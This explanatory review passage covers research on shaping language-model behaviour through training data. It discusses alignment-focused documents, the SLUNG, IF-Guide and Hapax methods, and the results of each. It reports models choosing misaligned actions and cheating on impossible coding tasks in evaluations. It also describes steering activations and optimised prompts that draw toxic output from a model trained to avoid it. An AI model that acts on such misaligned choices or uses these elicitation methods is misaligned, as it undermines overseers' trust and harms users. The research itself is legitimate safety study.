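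Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. As with Gemini's answers, an example shows the model what it should do, which removing text does not. The artificial documents often described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, which the filtered model's training data would rarely have included.

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, first on conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, though it had done worse before it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a clearer representation of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target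 in post-training.

The good examples also worked when added only near the end of training. A model given 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout. Filtering lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks by one percentage point, and adding good examples lowered it by two to four. Each model was trained only once, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

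### How far the effect generalises

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same artificial documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Between pre-training and reasoning training, the researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this step. None of the three copies had safety training.

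On the two-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of seven. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither, perhaps because the documents had made alignment more prominent. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as trying to solve impossible coding tasks without cheating, the three were indistinguishable on average.

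This seriously limits what the first study shows. Text about AI can change how a model answers questions about AI, but after a lot of further training it may have little effect on how the model behaves elsewhere. However, the test does not settle whether filtering would work, because OpenAI only added text and did so after pre-training. It may also have added too little for a model of that size.

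### Learning to recognise toxic text without writing it

Toxic language falls between knowledge and behaviour, because a developer may want a model that never writes insults but still recognises them, for example to moderate a forum. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). The model reads the risky tokens, but training never rewards it for predicting them.

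One version uses loss masking. The other uses an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for giving a risky token $y$ a high probability $p_y$:

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\ln(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{unlikelihood}}}{\partial z_y} = p_y.$$

Here $z_y$ is the token's logit. The push against a risky token is 0.7 when its probability is 0.7, but only 0.01 when its probability is 0.01. Unlike gradient ascent, the unlikelihood loss therefore pushes only weakly once the model has stopped predicting the token.

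The researchers continued pre-training OLMo 1B, whose developers had already filtered most toxic text out of its training data. They used 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed the original toxicity filter. Models trained with either version of SLUNG wrote much less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same documents, and linear probes detected toxic comments better from their activations. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve detection, so the improvement depended on including the toxic ones. The unlikelihood version was slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because it had learned to avoid Reddit's style as well as the insults.

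In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about the invented authors from TOFU and treated the authors' names as risky tokens.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Loss masking | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied names from the questions, while the SLUNG models mostly wrote "he" or "she" and kept most of the factual knowledge. This is good evidence that training can separate understanding a word from writing it. But a model that understands toxic text would presumably need little fine-tuning to start writing it. Similarly, models in the medical experiments relearned medicine faster after loss masking than when the words had been hidden from them. SLUNG is therefore better suited to a company that keeps its weights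 private than to one that publishes them.

### Finding the tokens that teach toxicity

SLUNG relies on a classifier that recognises toxic sentences. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the tokens that most influence toxic output, whether or not those tokens look toxic.

They first tried removing whole examples. After training a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, they removed the most influential examples and retrained it from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half lowered it by a third, but also raised perplexity by 21%. The same problem arose with fine-tuning data in the OLMo-3 experiment and with pre-training data here, though only in a very small model.

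One difficulty was that the influential examples were full of ordinary words and punctuation. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on harmless output:

$$S_{ij} = -\left(\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}}\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_{ij}).$$

In this formula, $x_{ij}$ is token $j$ of document $i$, and $L$ is the loss on that token. The two $\bar g$ terms are the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and harmless completions, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss around the current weights. A high score means learning to predict the token makes toxic completions more likely relative to harmless ones. The researchers selected the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training text, and applied gradient ascent to them while training normally on the rest.

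In a billion-parameter model, IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than filtering did. The researchers sampled 25 completions for each prompt. At least one was toxic for 59% of prompts with an ordinary model, 36% after filtering out toxic examples and 6.5% with IF-Guide. Perplexity on web text rose considerably, from 18.7 to 22.2. When they applied the method to models that were already trained, toxicity fell by a similar factor and perplexity rose by no more than 6.5%.

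It is less clear whether IF-Guide removes the ability to write toxic text. In predictions read out from the model's intermediate layers, the average probability of toxic words never exceeded 0.004, which suggests that the model was not generating toxic text internally and then blocking it. But the researchers also found a direction in its final activations that seemed to suppress toxicity, and pushing the activations the opposite way led to toxic output on every prompt they tested. The model could evidently still produce such text, so at least part of the effect was suppression. Optimised prompts also made a 410-million-parameter version write toxic text 22% of the time, about half the rate for an ordinary model.

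### Suppressing the habit of copying

A program can identify exactly which training tokens lead a model to copy repeated text. If "Oslo harbour" appears twice in a document, a model can predict "harbour" the second time by looking back at what followed "Oslo" before. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model from scratch with a method they call Hapax, which masks the loss on every token the model could have predicted this way. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text.

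They tested copying with random token sequences that each appeared twice. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. A control after 5,000 steps showed that it mattered which tokens were masked. The ordinary model scored 93.7%, a model with the same number of tokens masked at random scored 93.5%, and the Hapax model scored 13.3%.

Hapax could still learn from the prompt in other ways. The researchers gave the models a few examples of a task, such as naming the capitals of countries, and asked for an answer that required more than copying. Averaged over 34 tasks, Hapax scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the examples contained the correct answer, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

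This worked much better than stripping bold from OLMo-3's fine-tuning data. Şahin and colleagues could find nearly every token that rewarded copying, and they masked those tokens before the model had learned to copy. But as with the masked medical words, training actively taught the model not to expect the tokens left out of the loss, and its accuracy at continuing repeated passages of ordinary text fell as training went on. The attention heads showed the same effect. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token to be copied, six made the model less likely to predict it, compared with two in the ordinary model.
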